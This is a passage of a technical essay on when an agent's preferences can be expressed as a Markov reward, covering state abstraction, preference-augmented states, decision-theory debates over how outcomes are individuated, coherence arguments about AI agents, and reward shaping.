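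Suppose an agent in the hall wants only to have seen the lamp both on and off at some time. Its utility is 1 for histories that include both settings and 0 for the rest. Without discounting, the change in utility is 1 on the step when the agent first sees the second setting, and 0 on every other step. The latest observation doesn't determine this reward, since seeing the lamp on gives a reward of 1 only if the lamp was off every time before. But bisimulation needs only three classes, for histories where the agent has seen one setting so far, has just seen the second for the first time, or had already seen both, so a goal about an entire history becomes a reward on a three-state process.

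With a discount, the conversion also requires the state to include the step number for as long as any reward is still to come. The reward has to cancel the discounting, so the same change in utility earns a different reward at each step.

Bowling and colleagues used this construction while examining the reward hypothesis, Richard Sutton's proposal that maximising the expected sum of a reward signal can account for all goals and purposes. They write that the hypothesis holds "trivially" under the four conditions. They add their fifth axiom because the hypothesis concerns a signal that the agent *receives*, and in general the agent can't compute a change in utility from what it has just observed. Even a bounded observer who hands out the reward could lack the memory to compute it.

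Building a joint state doesn't answer either objection. It makes the reward easy to compute from the state, but whoever updates the state must still remember everything needed to compute the reward from the history, so a history that was too long to store is still too long.

Bowling and colleagues make a related objection to defining a goal by the behaviour that counts as good. If the goal is a policy, the agent has nothing to work out except how to carry it out. Shah's reward has the same defect, because computing it requires already knowing what the policy would do.

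### Haskell's preference-augmented state

Haskell's July 2026 paper gives the most careful version of the construction. In it, a person lives for a fixed number of periods. In each period, one of finitely many physical states occurs, and the person decides how much to consume. The physical states follow a Markov chain that the person can't influence. A history lists the past physical states and consumption, and a life path is a history plus a plan for the remaining periods.

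The preferences compare life paths, including ones with different histories. One can therefore ask whether the same plan is better after a happy past than after a traumatic one. Haskell makes six assumptions about these comparisons:

- The person can compare any two life paths that have reached the same period, and the comparisons never form a cycle.
- Small changes in a life path never cause sudden jumps in the ranking.
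- If two plans start with the same consumption, and the first is at least as good as the second in every physical state that might come next, then it is at least as good now. This is dynamic consistency.
- In the last period, the ranking agrees with a given utility for complete histories.
- Consuming more now is better if the future stays equally good.
- The ranking of risky futures doesn't depend on current consumption, as long as the futures themselves stay equally good.

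A further technical assumption guarantees, among other things, that every risky future is exactly as good as some available future without risk. Haskell then proves that one can evaluate a plan by working backwards. If the plan $f$ starts with consumption $c$,

$$U_t(h,f)=W_t\big(h,\,c,\,M_t(h,\,U_{t+1})\big).$$

The function $M_t$ turns the uncertain utility of the next period into a single number, and $W_t$ combines this number with current consumption. Taking an ordinary expectation and adding a reward is a special case, but Haskell's framework also allows other attitudes to risk. At this stage, both functions may depend on the entire history, so the state is no smaller than before.

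The reduction merges two histories when they meet three conditions. They must end in the same physical state. The person must be indifferent between them whenever the same plan follows each. And they must remain equivalent after both are extended by the same consumption and the same next physical state. The third condition, like closure under extension, lets the person update the merged state without going back to the full history. Haskell calls the result the canonical preference-augmented state and proves that the backward evaluation works on it.

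Suppose, for example, that people enjoy only consumption beyond what they are used to, and that each period their habit moves halfway towards what they have just consumed. Starting from a habit of 0, someone who consumes 4 and then 2 ends up with a habit of 2, as does someone who consumes 0 and then 4. If nothing else about the past matters to them, the two histories merge whenever the physical state is the same. Economists usually assume that habit is the right thing to remember, whereas Haskell derives what to remember from the preferences.

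Haskell also proves that this state is minimal, meaning that any other summary of the past that supports the same backward evaluation is at least as fine. Suppose another summary merges two histories. It must record the physical state, so the histories end in the same one. It must give the right utility for every plan, so each plan has the same utility after both. And we must be able to update it, so the two histories still share a summary after the same next step. Backward induction from the last period then shows that the canonical state merges the two histories too.

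All of this takes the physical state as given. Haskell writes that it is "not subject to reduction", so it stays in the state even if the person doesn't care about it. How much must be added therefore depends on what the modeller counted as physical. Applying the three conditions to the hall shows this, though it goes slightly beyond Haskell's model because the agent controls the lamp. If the physical state is the lamp, the match reward requires adding the route. If the modeller had already included the route in the physical state, there would be nothing to add, although the agent would want the same things.

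The route reward also requires adding the route to the state, even though nothing the agent does in the hall affects that reward. This is because any given plan is better after going north than after going south, and Haskell's conditions record how good the future is, not only which choice is best.

The addition can include beliefs as well as tastes. For instance, a person's past may make them more pessimistic about which physical state comes next, even if the real chances depend only on the present one. Haskell gives extra conditions under which the two parts can be separated. The Bellman equation for planning also requires the available choices to depend only on the augmented state, so the planner has to assign different augmented states to two histories that leave the person with different choices, even if they are equally good in every other respect.

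### What each level of the hierarchy makes true by definition

Bisimulation, like the joint state, makes reward a function of the state. Lower levels of the hierarchy keep less information about reward, so they make a weaker claim true by definition.

| Level | What depends on the past only through the class | What may still differ within a class |
|---|---|---|
| Bisimulation | Reward, and the probability of each next class | The next observation |
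| $Q^\pi$-irrelevance | The value of each action under every policy that acts alike within classes | Immediate reward and the next class |
| $Q^*$-irrelevance | The value of each action if the agent acts optimally afterwards | The value of continuing in any other way |
| $a^*$-irrelevance | A best action and its value | The values of other actions |
| Policy-irrelevance | A best action | The value of that action |

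Under $Q^*$-irrelevance, the agent's ranking of inferior plans can still depend on parts of the past that the state leaves out. Take the two corridors from the earlier example and put three doors in the room at the end of each. The left door gives a reward of 1 in both rooms. The middle and right doors give 0.5 and 0 in the first room, but 0 and 0.5 in the second. $Q^*$-irrelevance only requires the value of the best plan to be the same, so it can merge the corridors, which are both worth 0.9. Yet an agent in the first corridor prefers the middle door to the right one, and an agent in the second prefers the right door to the middle one.

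A state can be much smaller if it only has to preserve the optimal Q-values approximately. Hutter groups histories whose optimal Q-values are nearly equal. The next class may depend on more of the history than the current class, so Hutter averages the rewards and transition probabilities over the histories in each class. The resulting process is Markov by definition. Its optimal policy is nearly optimal in the original environment, even if a small Markov decision process can't approximate that environment.

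The number of classes this requires has the same upper limit for every environment. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount of 0.9, Q-values lie between 0 and 10. We can cut this range into 1,000 bands of width 0.01 and put two histories in the same class if the Q-values of each action fall in the same bands. With two actions, there are at most a million classes, however complicated the reward is. A lamp needs far fewer, but the limit doesn't grow with the length of the history. If we keep only a best action and the band that contains its value, 2,000 classes are enough.

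At the bottom level, two classes of histories are enough. Choose an optimal policy that never randomises, and sort histories by which of the two actions it takes next. Each class then has an action that is optimal in all its members, as policy-irrelevance requires. The statement "what the agent does depends on the past only through the state" is now true of any agent with two actions that chooses optimally by its own reward, because the state is the agent's next action. Such a state would be of little practical use, since updating it generally requires the full history.

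One might hope to avoid this circularity by leaving reward out of the definition and using values instead. A theorem of Ni and colleagues shows that this often brings the reward back. Suppose that the class $z$ of a history determines the optimal Q-values, and that it also satisfies self-prediction, so that the class and the action fix the probability of each next class $z'$. Rearranging the equation for optimal Q-values gives

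$$\mathbb{E}[r\mid h,a]=Q^*(z,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'}Q^*(z',a')\,\big|\,z,a\big].$$

Every term on the right-hand side depends only on the class and the action, so the expected reward does too. For example, under the match reward, waiting in "match" has a Q-value of 10 and leads back to a class with value 10, so the reward must be $10-0.9\times10=1$. Pressing in "mismatch" has a Q-value of 9 and leads to a class with value 10, so the reward must be $9-0.9\times10=0$.

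Ni and colleagues wanted to show that an agent doesn't need a separate model of reward if it learns values and predicts its own next state. Several of the earlier methods they survey train representations this way. A learned state can therefore make reward Markov without being trained to predict reward, because it gets the information about reward from the values. The argument fails without self-prediction, since a class can then contain states with the same Q-value but different immediate rewards, as in the earlier example that separated bisimulation from $Q^\pi$-irrelevance.

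### What no choice of state can supply

The theorem applies to preferences that a reward function of history can represent, but some preferences have no such reward function. Making the state finer can't provide one, because the full history is already the finest possible state.

A reward function gives every policy a single number, so the preferences it represents are complete and have no cycles. It can't represent someone who is unable to compare justice with mercy, because equal numbers would mean that the person is indifferent between them. It also can't represent an agent that prefers one complete history to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. A more detailed state might reveal that an apparent cycle involved different outcomes, but it can't remove a cycle among complete histories, which already include every detail.

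Expected reward also requires the von Neumann–Morgenstern independence condition, under which mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which one the agent prefers. Suppose an agent scores lotteries by their average payment minus four times the variance. It prefers a certain payment of 1 to a certain payment of 0. Now suppose the agent receives each payment only if it wins a fair coin toss, and gets 0 otherwise. The first gamble has an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so it scores −0.5. The second always pays 0 and scores 0, so the agent now prefers it. The preference reverses because of what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way, not because of anything in the past.

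Bowling and colleagues discuss another example, in which an agent maximises one reward while keeping the expected total of a second reward at or above zero. The agent rejects an option that earns more of the first reward but breaks this limit, and chooses one that stays within it. If each option is mixed half and half with a sufficiently safe outcome, both mixtures stay within the limit, and the agent now prefers the mixture containing the option it rejected.

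The construction also assumes dynamic consistency. The return of a complete history is the reward up to some point plus the discounted return after it. If two plans differ only after $h$ occurs, the agent must therefore rank them the same way at the start as it does when it reaches $h$. Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but on the thirtieth day they would rather have $100 at once than wait for $110. No single reward function of history represents both preferences. We could use one reward for the person today and another for the same person a month later, but that would describe two sets of preferences. Haskell's construction has the same limit, since it takes a complete ranking without cycles and dynamic consistency as axioms.

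Discounting also limits which preferences rewards can express, however much the agent remembers. An agent might care only whether the lamp comes on infinitely often, which no finite part of a history can settle. But if rewards are bounded, two histories that agree for long enough have nearly equal discounted returns. No such reward can therefore give every history in which the lamp comes on infinitely often a higher return than every history in which it comes on only finitely often.

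Finally, no reward can distinguish between policies that produce the same histories. Abel and colleagues give an example with two states and two actions. The designer wants the agent to take the second action in the left state and the first action in the right state. But an agent that starts on the left and takes the second action never reaches the right state, so a policy that would take the wrong action there produces the same history as the one the designer wants, and earns the same return under any reward. Similarly, two agents in the lamp world might both go north and then behave identically, although one would have pressed the switch at every step if it had gone south. Someone who prefers one of these agents to the other cares about what they would have done, as people seem to when they want a friend who would have helped if asked. Bowling and colleagues exclude such preferences by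 assuming that the ranking of two policies depends only on the histories they produce.

### When the reward comes first

An engineer may not see why circularity is a worry, because in most applications somebody writes down the reward before anyone builds an abstraction. In Abel and colleagues' description of this arrangement, Alice has a task in mind and creates a reward to convey it, and Bob is a learning agent that maximises the reward. If Alice has already decided what Bob should want, it seems harmless for Bob to use her reward to decide what to remember, as when a coffee robot keeps track of unserved requests.

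This is a good defence of the claim that Bob can plan with the smaller state and still do as well as possible by Alice's reward. The claim has content because it can be false. For example, an agent that uses policy-irrelevance can go south under the route reward and earn 0 instead of 9, and a robot that has learned the wrong automaton may bring coffee that nobody ordered. The claim can be true even if Alice sees more of the environment than Bob does. In that case, $R(h,a)$ is the average reward given what Bob has seen, and the theorem still holds.

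The defence doesn't cover the claim that an agent's preferences are Markov when someone offers it as a discovery about the agent or as a premise for predicting its behaviour. In the dispute about coherence arguments, nobody had given the agent a reward. If an observer infers a reward from an agent's behaviour and builds the state from that reward, the reward will always depend only on the state. The same is true of any other agent whose behaviour fits a reward on histories, and Shah's construction supplies such a reward for every policy.

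## Defining outcomes by what the agent cares about

Decision theorists faced a version of this problem long before Shah and Ngo, but they had to decide what counts as one outcome rather than one state. Most of them require preferences to be transitive, so that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. This requirement constrains people only if A is the same thing in both comparisons, and someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can deny that it is.

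### Maurice stays at home

The standard example comes from John Broome, a philosopher and former professor of economics. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him, and Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home. He thinks it would be cowardly to turn down the mountains and stay at home, whereas turning them down for Rome is merely cultured. If $A \succ B$ means that Maurice prefers A to B, his preferences are

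$$H \succ R \succ M \succ H.$$

We can remove the cycle by splitting "home" in two. Let $H_R$ be staying at home when the alternative is Rome, and $H_M$ staying at home when the alternative is mountaineering. Then

$$H_R \succ R \succ M \succ H_M,$$

which is an ordinary ranking of four outcomes. For example, Maurice might value home at 2, Rome at 1, mountaineering at 0 and being a coward at −3. Then $H_R$ is worth 2 and $H_M$ is worth −1.

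That seems fair to Maurice, but the same redescription can make anyone's choices consistent. Suppose we always describe an option together with its alternative. Three options then give six outcomes, and each choice between two options compares one pair of outcomes, such as $H_R$ and $R_H$. No two comparisons share an outcome, so no cycle can form. With $n$ options, there are $n(n-1)$ outcomes in $n(n-1)/2$ separate pairs. If we assign utility 1 to the outcome the person would choose from each pair and 0 to the other, the person maximises utility whatever they choose. This is Shah's construction with the available options in place of the history.

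Filipović (2024) gives a less sympathetic example in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*. Herb buys shares in carmakers and wants only the highest return. He prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when he could have Volkswagen but likes it when the alternative is Renault. Treating Fiat as two different outcomes, depending on the alternative, makes his preferences transitive but doesn't help him get a higher return.

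### Sen and Tversky on consistency

The economist Amartya Sen doubted that choices could be consistent or inconsistent by themselves. In one of his examples, a guest takes one of two pieces of fruit and leaves the other for the host. The guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but takes the small apple over the big one out of politeness. *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) describes a diner who chooses apple pie over brownies, then switches to brownies after hearing that crème caramel is also available. The switch looks silly unless the diner takes the crème caramel as a sign that the kitchen has a good pastry cook.

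In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) called the idea of purely internal consistency "essentially confused". He argued that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. In a later essay, *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?*, he concluded that it is. He accepted that economists still have practical reasons to use consistency conditions, but thought any defence of them had to refer to something external.

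An experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman shows why we can't always accept the finer description. They told people that a disease would kill 600 unless someone acted. Most people preferred a programme that would save 200 to one with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. But when the options were described by deaths, most preferred a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would to the certainty that 400 would die. The two choices involve the same numbers of survivors with the same probabilities. Mamou (2018) points out in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* that these preferences are inconsistent only if "saved" and "not dead" describe the same outcome.

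One could treat the two versions as describing different outcomes, but few people who saw them side by side would want to. In the fruit example, the finer description gives the guest's reason, while here it would hide a mistake. Sen's point is that we can't distinguish the two cases by looking only at the pattern of choices.

### Broome's rule

Broome wanted to count two outcomes as distinct exactly when some difference between them could rationally lead someone to prefer one to the other. He called such a difference a justifier. Alternatively, we can allow any distinction but require people to be indifferent between outcomes that have no justifier between them.

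Broome regarded the two versions as essentially the same condition, and we can see why in terms of state abstraction. The first version merges outcomes into classes and defines utility on the classes. The second defines utility on the original outcomes but requires it to be constant within each class, so both allow the same utility functions.

The rule was part of an argument against a view named after David Hume. *Can a Humean be moderate?* (Broome, 1993) describes a Humean as someone who believes that no preference is irrational by itself, not even preferring the destruction of the world to the scratching of one's little finger. An extreme Humean places no further limits on preferences, while a moderate Humean believes that some combinations of preferences are irrational, including those that violate transitivity.

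Broome argued that the moderate position is unstable. If people can distinguish outcomes however they like, transitivity doesn't restrict their choices. To prevent this, the moderate has to say that Herb may not prefer Fiat-instead-of-Renault to Fiat-instead-of-Volkswagen. But that means condemning a single preference, which a Humean can't do. So the moderate Humean must either become extreme or stop being a Humean.

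The rule doesn't depend on what the agent actually prefers, so it isn't circular in the way a joint state is, and a person can violate transitivity under it. But it is hard to apply, because to find out whether a set of preferences is rational, we must already know which preferences between finely described outcomes are rational. Broome answers that a justifier has to affect how good the outcome is. If it really would be cowardly for Maurice to turn down the mountains and stay at home, staying at home is a worse outcome in that case.

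In Filipović's harder version of the story, Maurice expects to spend his time at home watching a documentary about mountains, and he would feel silly doing that after refusing to climb one. It isn't obvious whether feeling silly makes the outcome worse in Broome's sense. If it does, Herb's hatred of Fiat may count too. If it doesn't, the rule requires Maurice to ignore something he cares about, and he may wonder what he gains by being rational. Buchak's review of Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality* reports the related objection that a decision theory about which outcomes are better could assess choices but couldn't guide action, because people can't use the betterness relation in practical reasoning.

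Even Broome's commentators disagree about the original case. Mamou takes the rule to imply that Maurice's two ways of staying at home are the same outcome, while Filipović takes it to imply that they are different outcomes if refusing the mountains is cowardly. Filipović's reading fits better with Broome's view that goodness determines whether outcomes differ, but the disagreement shows how much the rule depends on the judgment of whoever applies it.

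### Dreier's imagined choices

Dreier (1996), in *Rational preference*, tried to defend the moderate Humean by using more of the agent's own preferences. If Maurice prefers $H_R$ to Rome and Rome to mountaineering, transitivity requires him to prefer $H_R$ to mountaineering. He could never face that choice, because staying at home when mountaineering is on offer is $H_M$. But he can imagine staying at home without being a coward and ask whether he would prefer it to mountaineering. If he wouldn't, his preferences are intransitive even after the redescription.

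A person can fail this test, so it has some content, but it relies on an unusual kind of preference. Broome (1999), in *Ethics out of Economics*, adopts for the sake of argument a definition common among economists, under which someone prefers A to B if they would choose A when given a choice between the two. Under that definition, it is unclear what a preference between $H_R$ and mountaineering could mean.

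Mamou also objects with the example of Mauricette, who makes the same three choices as Maurice but for different reasons. She prefers mountaineering to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. She prefers home to Rome because a trip to Italy makes her homesick if she knows she could have stayed at home. If asked Maurice's question, she would say that she prefers skiing to staying at home in any case. She therefore fails the test, although her preferences seem as reasonable as his.

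Dreier could reply that it was the wrong question, because in her case we should split Rome and not home. But then we need to know which option to split. We could split them all and ask for a complete ranking, as Mamou considers, but a person would then have to imagine many choices they could never face. Three options give 15 pairs of outcomes, and a person could face only 3 of them. Ten options give 4,005 pairs, and a person could face 45.

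Herb can pass the test too. He may well say he prefers Fiat-instead-of-Renault to Volkswagen, which would make his ranking transitive. Filipović objects that this gives us no reason to call his preferences rational. The test can show that a person's imagined preferences are consistent without showing that the distinctions behind them are sensible.

The test is also hard to apply from outside. Grace argues that behaviour isn't coherent just because an observer can find a coherent explanation for it, since coherence arguments are about how behaviour fits with the agent's internal preferences. We can find Maurice inconsistent only if we have independent evidence of what he would prefer in imagined cases, because if we infer those preferences from his choices, we can always fill them in so that he passes.

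Haskell's preference-augmented state also depends on comparisons between options that no one can actually choose between. For example, someone who has had a traumatic past can't choose a happy one instead.

### Properties and relevant descriptions

According to Mamou, Pettit (1991) argued in *Decision theory and folk psychology* that the problem arises because decision theorists assign desires to whole prospects, such as eating a small apple, whereas people want prospects for their properties. A trip to the cinema can be attractive because the film is good and unattractive because it will disappoint one's mother. Pettit concluded that decision theory needs an outside account of when two outcomes are the same, based on properties and on how people ordinarily explain one another's behaviour.

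A property can give the theory content if it has to matter in more than one choice. Maurice's explanation assigns −3 to being a coward. Suppose someone offers him a canoe trip, which he values at −0.5 because it frightens him, and refusing it to stay at home would be cowardly. With that penalty, home is worth −1, so he should go canoeing. If he stays at home, cowardice doesn't explain his choices as he said it did.

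But "chosen when Volkswagen was available" is also a property, and it may matter in only one choice. If we allow such properties, the original problem returns. Filipović argues that banning them isn't enough, since Herb could say instead that Italian shares will do worse than German ones because of Italy's subordination to Germany in the Second World War. Here a Humean can criticise Herb, because Hume allowed that a preference can be unreasonable if it rests on a false judgement. But that criticism is of Herb's beliefs about shares and doesn't depend on transitivity.

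Mamou thinks that choosing the right description of a decision problem is a job for a separate theory of representation, and that Broome wrongly gave it to decision theory. A decision theorist assumes that the description already includes everything the agent cares about. In textbook bets on the colour of a ball, for instance, the theorist assumes that the agent cares about the money and doesn't also enjoy looking at red balls. Maurice's three-outcome and four-outcome descriptions can't both be right in this sense. He is irrational if the three-outcome description is right, but not if the four-outcome one is. If a theory of representation settled which is right, the moderate Humean would be free to require only consistency within a given description.

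This is a good account of what decision theorists do, but it moves the circularity into the choice of description. Filipović points out that Herb cares which shares he is turning down, so a description of everything he cares about has to include which shares those are. The agent's interests determine both what counts as an outcome and how the outcomes rank, so any reason for ranking A in two different places is also a reason to treat it as two outcomes. Transitivity will rarely rule anything out unless the theory of representation sometimes counts outcomes as the same even though the agent cares about the difference.

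One might hope to avoid the choice of description by using Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which the value of a coarse outcome is the average of the finer outcomes it contains, weighted by their probabilities. If Maurice is equally likely to be turning down Rome or the mountains when he stays at home, the value of staying at home is

$$\tfrac12 \times 2 + \tfrac12 \times (-1) = 0.5.$$

This average is between Rome's value of 1 and mountaineering's value of 0, so the preferences no longer form a cycle. But ranking the options by their averages gives the wrong answer for both choices involving home, since Maurice prefers home to Rome and mountaineering to home. A planner that averages over states with different values can make the same kind of mistake. Mamou also concludes that Jeffrey's theory doesn't settle whether Maurice is rational, because Maurice can still say that "home" didn't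 accurately describe what he was choosing.

### From outcomes to states

If we distinguish outcomes by everything the agent cares about, as the joint state distinguishes histories, the agent's preferences can't depend on anything we leave out. Broome's rule is more like first fixing the state by a standard that doesn't depend on the agent, then asking whether the agent's preferences are Markov relative to it. Filipović suggests instead that we stop redescribing outcomes and accept that transitivity is a requirement only in some domains. It could then apply to Herb's investments but not to Maurice's holidays. Likewise, we could keep a simple state and accept that some reasonable preferences aren't Markov relative to it.

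The comparison fails in two places. First, depending on the available options is different from depending on the past. Suppose Maurice receives a letter each year that offers him two of his three options, and he treats the letter as the current state. A reward that depends on state and action can then be 2 for staying at home after one letter and −1 after another. We can tell the letters apart without looking at his preferences because they lead to different sights. Taking the second option might lead to Rome after one letter and to the mountains after another. Maurice's preferences are therefore Markov relative to a reward-free state, even though they are intransitive over the three plain options. The same is true of Herb's. Maurice would violate the Markov condition if his answer to the same letter depended on whether he had refused the mountains ten years ago, and that refusal had no effect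 on anything he would see later.

Second, outcomes don't always work as a state that can be updated over time. The driver who wants to get home without using any street twice cares about only two outcomes, success and failure. Halfway home, neither has happened yet, and the driver needs to know which streets are already used. We can build a state by merging two unfinished drives if the same continuations are possible after both, and each continuation leads to the same outcome after either. This is Myhill and Nerode's construction again, with outcomes in place of membership of a language. Merged drives stay merged when both are extended in the same way, but there may be far more classes of drives than outcomes.

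### Wei Dai's partition

Wei Dai's reply to Ngo offers a standard for defining outcomes that lies between the agent's own interests and an objective theory of what is good. The disputed argument is AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that sufficiently optimised agents will appear coherent. Wei Dai understood it to mean that whatever process produces an agent, such as training or design, will tend to detect and fix behaviour that is clearly a loss by that process's standards. Wei Dai therefore proposes defining outcomes by what such processes might care about, so that two complete trajectories of the world count as the same outcome if no optimisation process in our part of the universe is likely to distinguish between them.

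Defining outcomes this way blocks Shah's construction. Suppose a robot twitches in some random sequence. Shah's utility function gives the highest score to trajectories with exactly that sequence. But no optimisation process is likely to care which random sequence the robot follows, so other random sequences belong to the same outcome, and no utility function on outcomes can favour one sequence over another.

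The definition refers to the preferences of a whole population, so a single agent can still violate it. Suppose the processes in the population care about when the hall's lamp is on, but not about the route. An outcome is then a sequence of lamp readings. Now suppose an agent with the match reward finds the lamp off. If it came from the north, it presses the switch once and then waits, which keeps the lamp on from the next step. If it came from the south, it leaves the lamp off. It prefers "off, on, on, …" to "off, off, off, …" when it comes from the north and the reverse when it comes from the south, so no single ranking of lamp sequences agrees with both preferences.

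This works only if we choose the population without looking at the agent. The match agent is itself an optimisation process that distinguishes trajectories by route. If it belongs to the population, the partition has to separate those trajectories too, so the agent can no longer violate it. The word "likely" helps somewhat, because a preference that almost no other process shares may not count. But the more kinds of process we include, the finer the partition becomes, and if we include every possible preference, each trajectory is a separate outcome.

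If an agent might be indifferent between outcomes, we can't show that it is incoherent just by watching what it does. Ngo pointed out that an agent indifferent between all outcomes can do anything without being incoherent, and that ruling out too much indifference makes the definition subjective. A commenter answered that ties are rare, because if we draw a reward function at random from a continuous distribution, the probability that more than one trajectory is optimal is zero. That helps if real preferences resemble random draws, but the route reward is a simple preference with many ties, since it makes every action in the hall equally good.

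Wei Dai wasn't sure what larger conclusion the repaired argument supported. Shah replied that he was arguing against inferring, from an agent's intelligence alone, that it maximises expected utility. He thought that conclusion was true but vacuous. People had drawn a substantial lesson from it, that the only way to influence a superintelligent system is through its utility function. Wei Dai answered that Yudkowsky's claim was about highly optimised agents, not all intelligent ones, and that Yudkowsky had described how one might build a powerful agent that wasn't highly optimised.

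Another participant noted that Yudkowsky gave only a 75% probability that agents powerful enough to matter for human survival would have undergone strong, general optimisation. Shah would have put it above 95% as he understood the words, but he didn't understand what Yudkowsky meant by them. Yudkowsky's example of a system without such optimisation was one that runs known algorithms on a lot of computing power, but Shah considered known algorithms highly optimised already. This is also a problem for Wei Dai's definition, because people who disagree about what optimisation is can't agree on which trajectories to merge.

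Ngo replied that an argument from the goals we expect agents to have rests on empirical facts, and that coherence theorems add little to it. He had already listed what would make the claim substantial in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (Ngo, 2019). We would have to group outcomes by the features people find important, leave out goals that extend over time, and assume that the agent has reasonable beliefs and isn't indifferent too often. He thought the mathematics no longer applied to such loosely defined concepts, and preferred to talk about "goal-directedness", which is openly subjective. He later added a note that he had lost confidence in his definitions of preferences over states and over trajectories, but still stood by the broad argument.

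The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem applies to any set of outcomes once someone has specified them, including Wei Dai's classes, so Ngo's objection seems too strong if it means that no theorem applies. But the theorem doesn't establish whether a given agent's preferences respect those classes. Grace describes three ways coherence might come about: agents may have reasons to reform themselves, the processes that make them may favour coherence, and coherent agents may outcompete others. Wei Dai's partition fits the second, since it is based on the makers' standards. An agent that reforms itself would use its own standards, so it could keep any preference its makers had failed to notice.

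Another commenter proposed using the smallest class of outcomes that captures everything the agent cares about. This class would be larger than the set of states but smaller than the set of trajectories, since preferences over whole trajectories would allow visibly stupid behaviour. Ngo answered that nobody had shown that the theorem has important implications where its assumptions don't hold. For example, an agent that follows moral rules regardless of the results might serve its goals best by violating those assumptions. The proposal also can't exclude visibly stupid behaviour in an agent that cares about behaving that way, because it defines outcomes by what the agent cares about.

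## What the claim rules out when the state is fixed first

The predictive states of an environment don't depend on what an agent wants in it. If we fix them before looking at the agent's preferences, the claim that those preferences are Markov can be false.

### A preference that fails

In the hall, the predictive states are "lamp on" and "lamp off". When an agent with the match reward finds the lamp on, it should wait if it came from the north and press if it came from the south.

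Now take any reward function $r(z,a)$ of the predictive state $z$ and the action $a$. Both histories end in "lamp on", and the predictive state also fixes the odds of every later predictive state. Waiting therefore has a single optimal Q-value in "lamp on", and so does pressing. To make waiting strictly best after going north, we need

$$Q^*(\text{on},\text{wait}) > Q^*(\text{on},\text{press}),$$

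and to make pressing strictly best after going south, we need the opposite. A reward that makes the two equal doesn't help, because both actions are then optimal after both histories. So the agent's preferences aren't Markov relative to the predictive state.

The argument doesn't depend on the value of the discount. It still holds if the discount varies with the state and action, as Pitis allows, or if the reward also depends on the next predictive state. In each case the two histories have the same Q-values.

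An observer could easily miss the failure. The agent is indifferent between the two routes, so it might always go north and then keep the lamp on, exactly as an agent with the lamp reward might. To tell the two agents apart, the observer has to know what each would do after going south.

### Paying the same reward at another time

The route reward also depends on something the predictive state leaves out. It is 1 at every step in the hall after going north and 0 after going south, regardless of the lamp. One might conclude that this preference isn't Markov either.

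But suppose we replace those rewards with a single reward of 9 for going north at the fork. A stream of 1s that starts one step later has a discounted return of $0.9 \times 10 = 9$, so every policy keeps its expected return. The fork is its own predictive state, so the new reward is a function of predictive state and action. The preference is therefore Markov, and only the timing of the original rewards made it seem otherwise.

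*RUDDER* (2018), which deals with delayed rewards, defines a reward redistribution as a fixed procedure that spreads the total reward of each state-action sequence differently along that sequence. *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL* (2025) applies the idea to agents that see only part of the state. It proves that two environments have the same optimal policies if they differ only in when the rewards arrive. *RUDDER* sums rewards without discounting. With a discount, we multiply a reward by $\gamma$ for each step we move it earlier, so 10 on arrival in the hall becomes 9 at the fork.

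A more general way to change a reward without changing the preference is potential-based shaping. Choose any bounded function $\Phi$ of the history and let

$$R'(h,a) = R(h,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(h') \mid h,a] - \Phi(h).$$

In the discounted sum, each $\Phi$ term cancels with the one from the step before. Only the first remains, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the ranking stays the same. For the route reward, we can set $\Phi$ to 10 in the hall after going north and 0 everywhere else. The new reward is then $1 + 9 - 10 = 0$ in the hall and 9 for going north.

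Abel and Ho compare shaping to rephrasing a sentence without changing its meaning. They imagine a runner who wants to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours and, to stay motivated, also aims to beat the previous day's time. Unless getting slower also counts as a loss, the runner's best strategy is to keep slowing down and speeding up again forever.

To refute the claim that a preference is Markov, we therefore have to show that every reward representing the preference, not just one, depends on more than the state.

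Fortunately, we need to calculate only one of them. Pick a reference plan that ignores the past, such as always taking the first action, and let $\Phi(h)$ be the value of following that plan after $h$. The shaped reward becomes

$$R'(h,a) = Q^{\text{ref}}(h,a) - V^{\text{ref}}(h),$$

which is what the agent gains by taking action $a$ once and then going back to the plan. If this gain is the same for all histories in a predictive state, then $R'$ is a function of predictive state and action, and the preference is Markov.

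If the gain differs between two histories in the same predictive state, no reward on predictive states can represent the preference with the same discount. This assumes that the preference covers randomised policies, as the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires. Any two rewards that represent such a preference give returns that differ only by a positive factor and a constant. The factor rescales all the gains equally, so unequal gains stay unequal, but a reward on predictive states would have to give both histories the same gain.

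Here are the gains from pressing the switch once, relative to a reference plan of waiting forever. The last row uses a new reward, the stakes reward. For each step with the lamp on, it gives 2 after going north and 1 after going south.

| Reward | North, lamp on | South, lamp on | North, lamp off | South, lamp off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp reward | −9 | −9 | 9 | 9 |
| Route reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
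| Match reward | −9 | 9 | 9 | −9 |
| Stakes reward | −18 | −9 | 18 | 9 |

The lamp and route rewards pass because the gain doesn't depend on the route. The match reward fails because the sign of the gain changes with the route. The stakes reward also fails, even though the agent wants the lamp to be on regardless of the route it took and never has to remember that route to decide what to do.

To see what goes wrong with the stakes reward, suppose the agent tosses a coin at the fork to choose between north and south. In the first plan, it keeps the lamp on after going north and off after going south, and in the second it does the reverse. The agent prefers the first plan, which is worth about 8.8, to the second, which is worth about 4.7. But every reward on predictive states values the plans equally, because the agent keeps the lamp on half the time under both, and the predictive state records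 no difference between them.

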